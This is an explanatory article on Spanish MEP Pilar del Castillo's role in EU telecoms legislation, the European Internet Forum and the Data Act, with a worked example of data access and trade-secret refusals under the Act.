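# Pilar del Castillo on EU digital legislation, the Data Act and AI regulation

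## Her career and her work on telecoms law

Pilar del Castillo Vera (born 1952) is a Spanish politician of the conservative People's Party who has sat in the European Parliament since 20 July 2004. She belongs to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest, centre-right group, and to the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE). Most of her work has concerned the rules for telephone networks, the internet and data, and she has led the Parliament's work on several of the laws that now govern them. The most widely noticed is probably the law that ended roaming charges. The most recent is the Data Act, which covers who may obtain and use the data that connected products generate.

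Del Castillo came to digital legislation from political science. Born in Nador, then part of the Spanish protectorate in Morocco, she studied law in Madrid, took a master's degree at Ohio State University on a Fulbright scholarship, and wrote a doctoral thesis on the funding of political parties in Western democracies. She taught at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, and from 1996 to 2000 directed the Centre for Sociological Research, the state institute that surveys Spanish public opinion. Prime Minister José María Aznar then made her minister of education, culture and sport, and she served until the change of government in April 2004. An estimated 100,000 students and staff protested against her overhaul of the public universities on 1 December 2001. She entered the European Parliament three months after leaving office, and in 2020 she joined its special committee on artificial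 intelligence, which studied the subject but had no power to legislate.

### How an EU law takes shape

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, then have to agree on a single text.

In the Parliament, the proposal goes to a committee, which appoints one member as rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts the Parliament's position, in practice a long list of amendments to the Commission's text, and later leads its negotiators. Each of the other political groups can appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the proposal and negotiates for that group. Other members table amendments, often hundreds of them, and the rapporteur and shadows try to combine these into compromises. The committee votes, and the full Parliament (the plenary) confirms the result or changes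 it. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues, and both Parliament and Council must still adopt it.

A rapporteur drafts the text but needs a majority to pass it, so a text with del Castillo's name on it may contain provisions she argued against. A shadow rapporteur's influence depends on her political group, and the EPP has considerable influence because few majorities form without it.

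The kind of law the Commission proposes also matters. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive sets out what national laws must achieve and each country then writes its own, which can lead to delay and variation.

### Roaming and net neutrality

Del Castillo's first major telecoms law dealt with who should supervise the operators. In 2007 Viviane Reding, then telecoms commissioner, proposed a European authority to oversee the national markets. Many governments disliked the idea of a "super-regulator". The Parliament, with del Castillo as rapporteur, pushed for a looser body. This led in 2009 to the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications (BEREC), in which the national regulators jointly issue opinions and guidelines but keep their own powers. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* of her also lists two non-binding reports, on cloud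 computing and on a digital agenda for 2015, and the first EU directive on network security, which she handled for ITRE while another committee led.

In September 2013 Neelie Kroes, the commissioner who had taken over the digital portfolio, proposed the Telecoms Single Market regulation, a package covering spectrum, operators' licences, consumer contracts, roaming and net neutrality. The final regulation contained little beyond the rules on roaming and net neutrality.

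Roaming charges arise because a phone abroad runs on a foreign operator's network. The foreign operator bills the home operator a wholesale price, and the home operator used to bill its customer a surcharge, often far above that cost. Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should treat all traffic equally, whoever sends it and whatever it contains. A provider bound by it cannot slow down a rival's video service or sell one company faster delivery than its competitors get. Operators argued that some services, such as television over broadband or medical uses where a delay is dangerous, need a guaranteed quality that the ordinary internet cannot give. These were called "specialised services", and the dispute in 2014 was over how wide an exception to make for them.

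ITRE adopted del Castillo's report on 18 March 2014 by 30 votes to 12, with 14 abstentions. The report let operators sell specialised services of higher quality, such as video on demand or cloud applications for business, so long as these did not harm the availability or quality of ordinary internet access. Digital rights groups and many Socialist, Liberal, Green and Left members saw a loophole. On their reading, the definition of a specialised service depended on how an operator delivered it and hardly at all on whether it needed special delivery. They thought an operator could therefore deliver an ordinary application separately and charge for doing so, leaving a start-up that could not pay to compete with a slower service.

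The plenary closed much of that gap on 3 April. Amendments from those groups added a definition of net neutrality and limited specialised services to those that need the enhanced quality to function. They also barred providers from discriminating between functionally equivalent services. The amended text passed by 534 votes to 25, with 58 abstentions. It set 15 December 2015 as the end date for roaming surcharges. Del Castillo therefore entered the trilogues with a position stricter on operators than the one the committee had adopted.

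The governments wanted less on both counts, and the deal of June 2015 reflects it. Regulation 2015/2120 ended roaming surcharges on 15 June 2017, eighteen months later than the Parliament had asked, with a fair-use limit to stop people living permanently on a cheap foreign contract. Its articles use neither "net neutrality" nor "specialised services". Article 3 obliges providers to treat all traffic equally, subject to reasonable traffic management, and then allows services "other than internet access services" on these conditions:

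- The special treatment must be necessary for the quality that the service requires.
- The network must have enough capacity to carry the service on top of ordinary internet access.
- The provider may not offer it as a replacement for internet access, or let it degrade other users' access.

The necessity test recognisably came from the plenary. The law has no explicit rule on zero-rating, the practice of not counting favoured applications towards a customer's data allowance, and in October 2015 the Parliament voted down amendments that would have tightened the text. Campaigners saw this as a defeat. That now looks too pessimistic, because in 2020 and 2021 the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 3 strictly and ruled against several zero-rating offers.

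### The Electronic Communications Code

The European Electronic Communications Code (Directive 2018/1972) was a bigger job. It merged four older directives into one rulebook and centred on a long-running dispute about how to get new networks built.

Most European countries have one operator that inherited the national telephone network from the state. Rivals cannot afford to dig up every street again, so regulators make the dominant operator rent them its lines, usually at a controlled price. This brought competition and lower bills, but it may also have weakened the incentive to build new networks. A dominant operator that lays fibre across a city bears the loss alone if few customers sign up, but if many do, the regulator can order it to share the new lines with competitors who risked nothing. Those competitors can also keep renting instead of building their own.

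The Code tried to shift that balance without giving up on access:

- **Access.** Regulators keep the power to impose access on operators with "significant market power", after an analysis of the market. They also gain some power over the last stretch of wiring into buildings, whoever owns it.
- **Co-investment.** A dominant operator can invite rivals to share the cost and risk of a new fibre network. If the offer is fair and open and at least one rival takes it up, the regulator will normally leave the new network free of access duties. Rivals that stay out keep access of the quality they had before.
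- **Spectrum.** Holders of licences for mobile broadband frequencies get at least 20 years of predictable rules, typically a licence of 15 years or more with an extension. The Commission had asked for 25.

The same negotiations also led to caps on what consumers pay for calls and text messages from their own country to another EU country. Since May 2019, the limits have been 19 cents a minute, before tax, for calls and 6 cents for a text message. The Parliament had pressed for the caps, and operators had opposed them.

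Del Castillo presented the Code as the way to get 5G and very fast fixed networks built, because it would give investors the predictable rules they needed. She was still pressing for new networks in September 2024, when she called in plenary for "a 5G and 6G network infrastructure where innovation can nest". The quotation comes from a machine translation of her speech published by the German party Partei des Fortschritts.

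New entrants, who depended on regulated access, objected most to co-investment. If a single partner is enough to release the dominant operator from its duties, a market that used to have five firms can end up with two, and a small provider without capital cannot afford to take part. Long licences raise a similar worry in mobile, since newcomers cannot bid for frequencies that incumbents already hold. There was also a fear that consumers would face higher prices. Supporters replied that access rights have no value if nobody builds the network.

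It is hard to tell who was right, because most member states applied the Code late. Twenty-four of the 27 missed the deadline of 21 December 2020 for writing it into national law, and in 2022 the Commission took ten of them to court, including Spain.

### The Digital Networks Act

On 21 January 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Networks Act, which would repeal the Code and the current BEREC regulation and amend Regulation 2015/2120. Because the act would be a regulation, the same rules would apply in every member state, as De Luca (2026) explains in *Digital networks act legislation*, written for the Parliament's research service. The proposal therefore reopens nearly everything that del Castillo negotiated in telecoms. The Parliament decides on it "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's *Digital Networks Act* summary.

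This time del Castillo is the EPP's shadow rapporteur rather than the rapporteur. *EU Parliament roles assigned for Digital Networks Act, Cybersecurity Act* (Tar, 2026) reported that ITRE chose Michał Kobosko, a Polish member of the centrist Renew group, as rapporteur in February. The proposal has some political priority. According to the Council of the European Union, a roadmap that the heads of the three institutions signed in April lists it among the main things to deliver.

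The sharpest dispute is over "network fees", payments that large operators have wanted since at least 2012 from the big online platforms whose traffic they carry. The Commission left such fees out of its proposal, as Agence Europe's *With Digital Networks Act, European Commission definitively abandons introduction of "network fees"* reported when the proposal was published. It did include a conciliation mechanism for disputes between operators and platforms. In *State of Play of the Digital Networks Act*, Álvaro Alonso sets out the view of Telefónica, the Spanish operator, that conciliation should be mandatory and binding because platforms have more bargaining power.

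Kobosko's draft report moves much closer to the operators' position. It would make dispute resolution compulsory and create a category of "significant traffic provider" for any company that originates or delivers at least 2% of the internet traffic reaching users in the EU, on average at peak hours over the previous calendar year. Loi (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, calls this network fees under another name. She was writing for a project of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include several of the platforms that might have to pay, so her opposition is unsurprising, but two of her objections hold up. Customers request the traffic and already pay their provider to deliver it, and it is unclear how anyone would measure 2% across a decentralised network.

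Net neutrality is also being debated again. In June a draft opinion leaked from the Parliament's internal market committee, which advises ITRE on the Act. In its *Analysis of the IMCO Draft Opinion* (2026), the digital rights group epicenter.works warned that the draft's amendments would open loopholes for "paid fast lanes", nearly the same complaint as in 2014. epicenter.works, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Internet Society led 41 signatories in objecting to parts of the Act, according to Aliperto's *Dna, le associazioni dei consumatori* (2026). The GSMA, the mobile operators' lobby, wants the EU to go further in withdrawing rules it regards as overlapping, including those on net neutrality, according to Telecompaper's *EU telecom industry, consumer groups step up lobbying on Digital Networks Act*.

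The proposal revives the bargain between investment and competition in a stronger form, moving from long spectrum licences to indefinite ones. Telefónica wants this to cover existing licences too, many of which expire before 2030, and wants access regulation to become the exception. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society groups, sees the investment benefits of longer licences but asks for safeguards on competition and cautions against weakening the access regime too early. In BEREC's *Competition* (2026), the regulators' incoming chair, Alejandra de Iturriaga, treats competition as a driver of investment. BEREC and parts of the industry have also questioned the proposed "passport", which is meant to make it easier for an operator to work across the EU, according to Agence Europe's *Industry and BEREC question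 added value of European passport*.

heise online's *Digital Networks Act* (2026) covered the Parliament's opening text on 23 October. Six days later, by Loi's account, the draft was approaching the stage at which committee members table their amendments. The committee vote and the trilogues were still to come.

Del Castillo's view of the Act is hard to document. The speeches in the Partei des Fortschritts collection run from September 2024 to December 2025, before the proposal existed. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank on regulation, invited its members to a breakfast with her on 30 September to discuss the state of the negotiations, but under the Chatham House rule, so remarks made there cannot be attributed. The invitation mentions competitiveness and "the ability and the incentives to invest", but that is CERRE's wording. In February 2025 she told the plenary that Europe had to remove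 the barriers in its internal market, whose continental scale she called "our best asset". From this and her work on the Code, one would guess that she is friendly to longer licences and easier cross-border operation. Neither shows where she stands on the 2% threshold, where the EPP's votes could well decide the outcome.

### The European Internet Forum

Del Castillo also chaired the European Internet Forum for 15 years. The Forum is outside the Parliament's formal structure, and members use it to meet the companies that their laws affect. According to the Forum's *Political Leadership for Digital Society*, three members from different political groups, James Elles, Erika Mann and Elly Plooij-van Gorsel, founded it in March 2000. It was called the European Internet Foundation until 2014. It runs debates and other events on digital policy, and says it takes no positions of its own. Over 100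 organisations belong to it, including companies, trade associations and non-governmental groups.

Its only income is the fees these organisations pay. For 2026 a large company pays €11,000 and a small or medium-sized one €2,200. An association pays €2,200 if it has corporate members and €550 if it has none. Members of the Parliament join for free.

Power in the Forum is split between a steering committee and a board. The steering committee, which a member of the Parliament chairs, sets the strategy and approves the programme. The board handles money and administration. Members of the Parliament may not sit on the board, and the statutes require that the business members' candidates hold a majority of its seats. Everyone on the board also sits on the steering committee.

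Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, succeeded del Castillo as chair of the steering committee on 1 October 2024, according to the European Internet Forum's *Welcome Reception for the new European Parliament* (2024), though parts of the Forum's site still list del Castillo as chair. Del Castillo had held the post for fifteen years, since about 2009, and so was chair throughout her work as rapporteur on the Telecoms Single Market regulation, the Code and the Data Act.

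The main critic of such bodies is Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying. The European Parliament publishes a list of the cross-party groups it recognises as "intergroups", and notes that unofficial groupings do not appear on it. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobbying under the radar continues* (2015) argued that forums linking members with industry escaped the transparency rules for intergroups and could hide their members and funding. It named the Forum among the controversial ones, citing the undue influence of large digital companies. Industry members interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory denied using such forums for lobbying, though some members of the Parliament conceded that the forums were used this way.

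The charge of secrecy does not fit the European Internet Forum today. It publishes its statutes, fees and board members' names, and requires member organisations to sign the EU's transparency register. It also refuses sponsorship of individual events, according to its *Join us* page.

The criticism about privileged access is harder to answer. A paying member can join the small committee, led by a member of the Parliament, that shapes an event's agenda. A digital rights group can do the same for €550, and Creative Commons, the free-licensing organisation, has a seat on the board. But Qualcomm holds the board's chair, and the European Internet Forum's *The driving forces behind our Forum* also lists people from Telefónica, Orange, Vodafone, Cisco and Microsoft. All of them sit on the steering committee with del Castillo and Kobosko, and the operators among them would gain from compulsory dispute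 resolution under Kobosko's draft. In 2026 the European Internet Forum also took both lawmakers and three other members to the mobile industry's annual congress in Barcelona, and thanked the GSMA for its hospitality.

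## What the Data Act does and how she shaped it

Del Castillo's influence is easier to trace in the Data Act than in her telecoms laws, because her first draft is public and can be compared with the final text. The law covers connected products, meaning devices that collect data on their use or surroundings and can transmit that data. Washing machines and aircraft turbines can both qualify.

The maker of such a device decides what it records and where the data go, and they usually go to the maker. The buyer often cannot get them. Recital 20 of the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) notes that manufacturers have this control "despite having no legal right to those data". (Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties of their own.)

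The European Parliament's *Duomenų aktas (diskusijos)* (2023), the transcript of the plenary debate under its Lithuanian title, contains several examples of why access to data matters for repair. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, complained that owners of electric cars have to use the brand's own garage because nobody else can get into the car's computer. Christophe Grudler, a French member of Renew, said that a railway company with better access to data from its trains could prevent breakdowns.

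When negotiators agreed on the law, the EPP Group's *Negotiation breakthrough on game-changing data law* (2023) promised certainty on "who owns this data". That is misleading, because the Act makes nobody the owner. It gives the buyer a right to obtain the data and pass them on, and under Article 4(13) the manufacturer can use non-personal data only under a contract with the buyer. The reasoning is that many people can use the same data at once without using them up, so exclusive rights would waste much of their value.

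### One machine, from purchase to repair

Suppose a factory buys a connected packaging machine from a large manufacturer and wants an independent repair firm to maintain it. The repair firm needs the machine's temperature, vibration and fault readings. Under the Act, the factory is the "user", as it would be if it rented or leased the machine. The manufacturer, which controls the data, is the "data holder".

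Article 3(2) requires the seller to explain, before the factory signs anything, what data the machine can generate, in what format and roughly what volume, and how to retrieve them. Machines that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also give the user direct access to the data by default, where relevant and technically feasible. With older machines, the factory will often have to ask for the data.

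Article 4(1) covers that request. The manufacturer must supply the data:

- free of charge and without undue delay;
- in a commonly used, machine-readable format, with the metadata needed to interpret them (what a reading measures and when the sensor took it, for example);
- at the same quality as the manufacturer itself gets;
- continuously and in real time, where relevant and technically feasible.

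If the readings identify the worker at the controls, data protection law also applies, and the manufacturer needs a valid legal basis to share them with the factory.

The factory can also tell the manufacturer to send the data straight to the repair firm, under Article 5(1). This costs the factory nothing, but the manufacturer may charge the repair firm. Article 9 allows "reasonable" compensation, which can include a margin and take account of what the manufacturer spent on collecting the data. If the repair firm is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME, broadly a firm with fewer than 250 staff) and is not backed by a larger company, the manufacturer can recover only the cost of making the data available, such as formatting and transmission. The manufacturer also has to show how it arrived at the price.

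Article 6 lets the repair firm use the data only for the purposes agreed with the factory, and the firm must erase the data once it no longer needs them. It may not pass them to a "gatekeeper", a very large platform that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act. It also may not use them to work out the manufacturer's economic situation or production methods.

Article 6(2)(e) bars the repair firm from using the data to develop a competing machine, and Article 4(10) bars the factory from doing the same. The ban covers only products. Recital 32 leaves people free to develop services with the data, so the repair firm can sell a maintenance service that competes with the manufacturer's own. If the firm uses the data to build a competing machine anyway, Article 11 lets the manufacturer demand that it erase the data and pay compensation, and in serious cases that it stop making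 the machine.

The manufacturer can refuse on some grounds, of which trade secrets are the most disputed. A factory that thinks a refusal is unjustified can go to court, complain to a national authority or, if the manufacturer agrees, take the case to a dispute settlement body. That body has 90 days to decide, and its decision is binding only if both sides agreed to that beforehand.

### Contracts and cloud services

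Article 13 makes unfair terms on data access and use non-binding when one company has imposed them on another, so that a stronger company cannot use a contract to take away a weaker one's right to data. For example, a term is always unfair if it gives the company that imposed it sole power to interpret the contract. The Commission had proposed this protection for SMEs only, and del Castillo's draft kept that limit, but the final law protects companies of any size.

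The chapter on cloud computing addresses how slow and expensive it can be for a company to leave the provider that holds its data and software. Article 25 limits the notice period to two months and the move normally to 30 days, or seven months if the provider can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Providers may currently charge no more than their own costs for a switch, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing. Custom-built services are exempt from some of these duties. A separate chapter requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments obtaining non-personal data in conflict with EU law.

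Del Castillo deserves little credit or blame for the cloud rules. The Parliament gave that chapter to its internal market committee, where Adam Bielan, a Polish conservative, led the work. Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said in the plenary debate that this committee had wrecked an ambitious attempt by the Commission to open up a market dominated by two companies. Two of del Castillo's own amendments, neither of which is in the final law, would have eased the rules for providers. One would have obliged them to remove only "significant" obstacles to switching, and the other would have dropped the upper limit on the longer transition period.

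### Which data the law covers

The European Parliament's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation* (2022) presents del Castillo's 94 amendments beside the Commission's wording. In it she accepted the basic principle that users must have access to their data and be able to share them. She also wanted to spare companies "new considerable additional costs and legal uncertainties", and many of her amendments narrow or clarify what a manufacturer must provide.

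According to Mangin's *Pilar del Castillo gives update on data*, del Castillo told ITRE on 26 October 2022 that she wanted the Data Act to cover raw and pre-processed data. She wanted to exclude data that software derives from them, to protect business secrets, and data from prototypes. Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Social Democrat, thought the draft was on the right track but warned that the exemptions, especially those based on company size, would be hard to define.

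The table compares the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the text the European Parliament (2023) adopted in March 2023, and the final law.

| Type of data | Commission, February 2022 | Parliament, March 2023 | Final law, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | In | In | In |
| Pre-processed data | No separate rule; data "in the form and format" the product generates | In, with the "minimal adaptations" a third party needs | In, but no duty to invest heavily in cleaning the data |
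| Metadata | No duty to supply them | In | In |
| Data derived by software | Out | Out | Out, unless user and data holder agree otherwise |
| Data from prototypes | No exclusion | Out | Out |
| Data that never leave the component | No exclusion | Depends on the maker's design choices | Out |

Nearly everything she asked for in October 2022 survived into the final law. The Commission's proposal already excluded derived data, so she was mostly defending that exclusion. Her draft added the metadata, the prototypes and the wording about minimal adaptations. Other members and the governments also worked on the text, so the matching wording doesn't prove that she alone was responsible.

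The line between pre-processed and derived data matters a lot to the repair firm. A vibration reading in standard units is pre-processed, so the firm gets it. If the manufacturer's software combines readings from several sensors to predict that a bearing will fail within two weeks, the prediction is derived, and the manufacturer can keep it. A fair argument for this is that the manufacturer paid to develop the software and rivals can write their own. Still, the prediction is probably what the factory most wants. The line also appears only in recital 15, so courts will have much to settle.

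Damian Boeselager of the Greens praised del Castillo's cooperation but told the plenary that the Parliament's text gave companies "a million excuses" not to share data and risked becoming a "data suppression act". The excuses he listed included security settings, trade secrets and "complex algorithms".

Her most important change may be a less conspicuous limit on which data users can get. The Commission wanted users to get the data "generated by" their use of a product. Del Castillo added that the data had to be accessible to the data holder, and excluded any that the product's design keeps inside a component. The final law has the same limits in its concept of "readily available data", which covers what the manufacturer obtains, or could obtain without disproportionate effort. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the data it has to share by designing a product that keeps more of it inside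 components. The European Parliament's *Data Act* (2023), a press release on the committee vote, openly described this as a choice for the manufacturer. But a manufacturer that locks data inside a component cannot use the data either.

Del Castillo was less successful in widening the exemption for smaller manufacturers. The Commission exempted micro and small enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff, and she wanted to exempt medium-sized ones too. Article 7 exempts a medium-sized firm's product only for its first year on the market. If the packaging machine came from a firm with 200 staff, the factory would have had no right to the machine's data under her draft, but under the law it has to wait a year at most.

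Some of her smaller changes also have counterparts in the final text, and not all of them favour manufacturers. The Commission would have made a data holder prove that it had not discriminated between the firms receiving its data. Under her draft and Article 8(3), it only has to supply information showing this. To protect users, she also proposed a ban on manipulating them out of their rights, for example through a misleading interface, and Article 4(4) contains a similar ban.

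### Data for public bodies

The Act also lets public authorities demand data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". Karen Melchior of Renew reminded the plenary that governments could struggle to get useful data quickly, as the pandemic had shown. The hard question was whether this power should extend to personal data.

The Commission proposed that requests should concern non-personal data "insofar as possible", which left room for exceptions. Del Castillo's draft would have removed them by barring requests for personal data and for anything covered by professional secrecy, because she considered such data too sensitive to share this way. The Parliament's position kept the limit to non-personal data.

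In the debate on 14 March 2023, Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, objected that the limit would make access considerably harder for public authorities in a crisis, when even pseudonymised data could help them find quick and effective solutions. (In pseudonymised data, names and other direct identifiers are replaced, often by codes, so linking the data to a person takes additional information.) One can see his point in an epidemic, when health authorities may need to know how people move between regions.

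Other members thought the Parliament's text was already too generous to governments. Marina Kaljurand, who later succeeded del Castillo at the European Internet Forum, said businesses would have to share much more with governments than she would have liked. Geert Bourgeois, a Belgian conservative, wanted very strict limits on the power.

The final law follows Breton's position on public emergencies and the Parliament's on everything else. In an emergency, an authority can request personal data, but only if it shows that non-personal data are not enough. It must request the personal data in pseudonymised form and notify the data protection authority. Outside emergencies, it can request only non-personal data, and only for a specific task laid down by law, such as producing official statistics. It must first exhaust other ways of getting the data, including buying them. This distinction seems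 sensible, since the case for personal data is much weaker when nothing is urgent.

The other issue was whether companies should be paid for their data. Mangin's account of the October 2022 meeting suggests that del Castillo wanted them to be paid in crises too, but her written draft kept data free when an authority was responding to an emergency. In other cases, the Commission had capped payment at costs plus a reasonable margin, but she made costs the minimum. Article 20 entitles companies to "fair compensation" that covers their costs and a reasonable margin, with an exception for some official statistics.

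She did not get her exemption for all SMEs here either. Small firms fared worse than under the Commission's proposal, which had exempted them from these requests. They now have to comply in an emergency, though they can ask for payment.

### The votes

None of these disputes seriously threatened the law. ITRE adopted del Castillo's report on 9 February 2023 by 59 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions. The plenary approved it as the Parliament's negotiating position on 14 March by 500 votes to 23, with 110 abstentions. Mangin reported in *European Parliament adopts its position for future inter-institutional negotiations on Data Act* that The Left abstained because it found the text weak on privacy.

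The trilogues ended with a deal on 27 June 2023. On 9 November the plenary passed the final law by 481 votes to 31, with 71 abstentions, according to Table.Media's *Data Act receives clear approval in Parliament* (2023). The Council adopted it on 27 November. The Act entered into force on 11 January 2024 and has applied since 12 September 2025.

### The economic case

Del Castillo argued for the law mainly on grounds of competitiveness. On 14 March 2023 she told the plenary that 80% of industrial data was "underused" and that the regulation should add EUR 270 billion to the EU's GDP by 2028. Both figures are weaker evidence for her argument than she suggested.

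She and the Parliament's February press release both credited the 80% figure to the Commission, but in the press release 80% of industrial data was "never used", a much stronger claim than her "underused". Angelika Niebler, also of the EPP, repeated the stronger version in the debate, while Kumpula-Natri attributed the number only to "some estimates". None of them explained how anyone had measured it. The Commission's own proposal opens with the more careful statement "Most data are unused", which gives no number.

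Even if the 80% figure were accurate, it would not show how much the law can achieve. The Act helps when someone wants data that the manufacturer will not share, but the figure also includes data that nobody will ever need, such as most readings from a sensor that records the temperature every second.

The EUR 270 billion figure also comes from the Commission, which used it to promote the proposal in February 2022. It would be a large effect, about 1.6% of the EU's GDP in 2023. Alin Mituța, who spoke for Renew, rounded it up to nearly EUR 300 billion and also predicted more than two million jobs, on the very generous assumption that users and companies could exploit the "entire potential" of the data. Any such forecast depends on how many users ask for their data, how many manufacturers comply and what people then do with the data, but del Castillo gave neither the assumptions behind the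 figure nor a range.

There are two more specific reasons to doubt the forecast. First, the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) accompanied the original proposal, before the Parliament and the governments narrowed its scope, so the Commission was assessing a somewhat different law. Second, the timetable is tight. The duty to build in direct access does not apply to older machines, and industrial machines often run for decades. Most of those in use in 2028 will predate the duty, so their owners will have to request the data.

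Marie Dauchy, of the far-right Identity and Democracy group, attacked the Act's economic logic. She compared it to the opening of state monopolies in the 1990s and said that it left the rest to the market, when the real question was why Europe had no digital giants of its own. She has a point that access to data does not create companies able to use them, but the factory and its repair firm can benefit without a European digital giant. Del Castillo's more modest claim, in the EPP Group's press release, is much easier to believe than the GDP figure. She said that data on how equipment runs would help factories, farms and construction companies improve their operations.

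### Since September 2025

It is too early to call the Act a success or a failure, because important parts of it are new or do not yet apply. The right to request data has applied for nearly fifteen months, but the design duty has applied for less than three, and the rules on unfair terms will not apply to certain long-running older contracts until September 2027. The Commission also made the Act harder to assess by proposing changes to it in November 2025, two months after it began to apply.

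Enforcement depends on national governments. As a regulation, the Act did not need the national laws that delayed the Electronic Communications Code, but each country still has to name an authority and set penalties. The Act sets no common maximum penalty, except in cases involving personal data, where data protection authorities can impose fines on the scale of those under the EU's privacy law. A company normally answers to the authority in the country where it has its main establishment. A Spanish factory can therefore file a complaint about a German manufacturer in Spain, but the German authority has jurisdiction over the manufacturer. Much will depend on how active the authorities are in the countries where the big machine makers are based.

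The law provides for better evidence than the forecasts offered. Every year, national data coordinators, an idea for which the legal affairs committee claimed credit, must report to the Commission certain refusals to share data, including those made on the grounds that disclosing trade secrets would cause serious harm. Dispute settlement bodies must publish annual figures on outcomes and the most common reasons for disputes. Public bodies' requests for data must normally be published online. The Commission must evaluate the whole Act by 12 September 2028, the year by which del Castillo expected the EUR 270 billion.

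## The dispute over trade secrets and the reopening of the Data Act

The rules on trade secrets were among the most contested parts of the Data Act and are now among the most likely to change. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Machine data can easily qualify. A competitor who could track a packaging machine's motor speeds and temperatures over thousands of cycles might work out how its controls operate without the years of development the manufacturer needed.

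A broad exception for trade secrets would leave users with little right of access to data. No office examines or registers trade secrets as patent offices do patents, so the manufacturer is the first to decide which of its data qualify. Almost all machine data are unpublished, and some competitor would usually like to see them. If manufacturers could refuse access just by calling data secret, they could withhold nearly all of it.

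In *European Parliament approves EPP-led data law* (2023), the EPP Group's press release from the day of the March plenary vote, del Castillo said the group's "fundamental principle" was that users must have access to the data and be able to share them. She also considered it essential that the rules on liability and transparency protect companies' trade secrets and intellectual property. She did not mention a right to refuse access, and the most natural reading is that users get even secret data but must handle them under agreed rules and answer for any breach.

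### How a manufacturer can refuse

Articles 4(6) to 4(9) of the Act cover requests from the user. Articles 5(9) to 5(12) set out nearly the same procedure for data that go to a third party, such as a repair firm:

1. The data holder identifies which data are trade secrets, including in the metadata. If the secret belongs to another company, such as a component supplier, that company does this.
2. Before any disclosure, the two sides agree on proportionate safeguards, for example a confidentiality agreement or a strict access protocol. A third party gets secret data only as far as its agreed purpose strictly requires.
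3. If they cannot agree, or the recipient breaks the safeguards, the data holder may withhold the secret data or suspend sharing.
4. In exceptional circumstances, the data holder may refuse a request despite the safeguards. It must demonstrate, for the specific data in question, that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. Relevant evidence includes how well countries outside the EU enforce trade secrets, how confidential the data are, and how new and unusual the product is.
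5. Whether it withholds, suspends or refuses, the data holder must give its reasons in writing and notify the national authority.
6. The user or third party can challenge the decision. On a complaint, the authority decides whether sharing must start or resume and on what conditions.

Recital 31 makes it hard to refuse a request. It describes serious economic damage as serious and irreparable loss, and adds that secrecy alone should not normally be grounds for refusal.

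In the packaging machine example, the factory asks the manufacturer to send the machine's data to the repair firm. The manufacturer marks the torque readings from the motors that fold the film as a trade secret, because they reveal how the machine avoids jams at high speed. It has no such claim over the temperature, vibration and fault readings, so it must send those. For the torque readings, it asks the repair firm to sign a confidentiality agreement and to open them only on a secure server. If the repair firm declines, the manufacturer can withhold only the torque readings.

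Suppose the repair firm accepts, but its analysts work in a country whose courts rarely enforce trade secrets. No rival has a comparable machine, and the manufacturer can show that it would probably lose the product's whole market if the torque readings leaked. It refuses to hand them over, explains why in writing and notifies the authority. A form letter declaring all the machine's data confidential would not meet the test for refusing. The repair firm complains, saying its engineers in Spain could do the analysis. The authority might order the manufacturer to share the readings on condition that they stay on a server in the EU.

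The text that del Castillo's committee adopted in February 2023 contained only part of this procedure. Data holders had to identify their secrets and could suspend sharing if the user broke the safeguards, and a national data coordinator would settle any dispute over the suspension. The governments added the exceptional refusal in their negotiating position that March. The Commission's original proposal had only required the necessary measures to protect secrets before disclosure. The law that emerged from the trilogues therefore gives manufacturers more protection than del Castillo's committee had asked for.

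### Criticism from both sides

Several members criticised the Parliament's text in the March 2023 debate. According to the European Parliament's transcript, Damian Boeselager, who warned of a "data suppression act", included the ban on developing competing products in his list of excuses and called the result "short-sighted protectionist policy". Elena Kountoura, a Greek member of The Left, accepted that companies need protection for their secrets but was concerned that they would make unjustified claims of secrecy to undermine users' rights. She wanted the trilogues to address this. Romana Jerković, a Croatian Social Democrat, made the same point in almost the same words in a written statement.

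Del Castillo did not respond to the criticism on trade secrets in either of her speeches. In the second, she thanked everyone and said she had noted their remarks. Others defended the text. Thierry Breton said the law should fully protect commercially sensitive data while avoiding heavy, artificial barriers to access, especially for smaller companies. Karen Melchior called the outcome "a balanced deal on trade secrets" that would lead to more sharing.

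The final law addresses Kountoura's concerns better than Boeselager's. Everything on Boeselager's list survived in some form, and negotiators then added the exceptional refusal in the trilogues. Kountoura's objection concerned abuse, and the law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer and lets an outside authority overrule it. The remaining weakness is that the authority must act "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline, so a factory with a faulty machine will probably call the manufacturer's own technicians long before a decision arrives.

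Geert Bourgeois supported the Act's aims but thought it still gave companies too little legal certainty and protection for their secrets and intellectual property. German industry shared these concerns. Table.Media described its resistance as strong from the outset, and reported on the eve of the final vote that companies feared legal uncertainty and chaotic supervision. In May 2023 Siemens, SAP and several other companies had warned the Commission that they might have to disclose core know-how and design data, even to competitors outside Europe. They asked for the right to refuse requests that put trade secrets at risk.

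Two of del Castillo's EPP colleagues had already answered such criticism in the debate. Angelika Niebler, herself German, said the negotiators had made sure business secrets would stay protected. Henna Virkkunen, from Finland, said they had found "a good balance".

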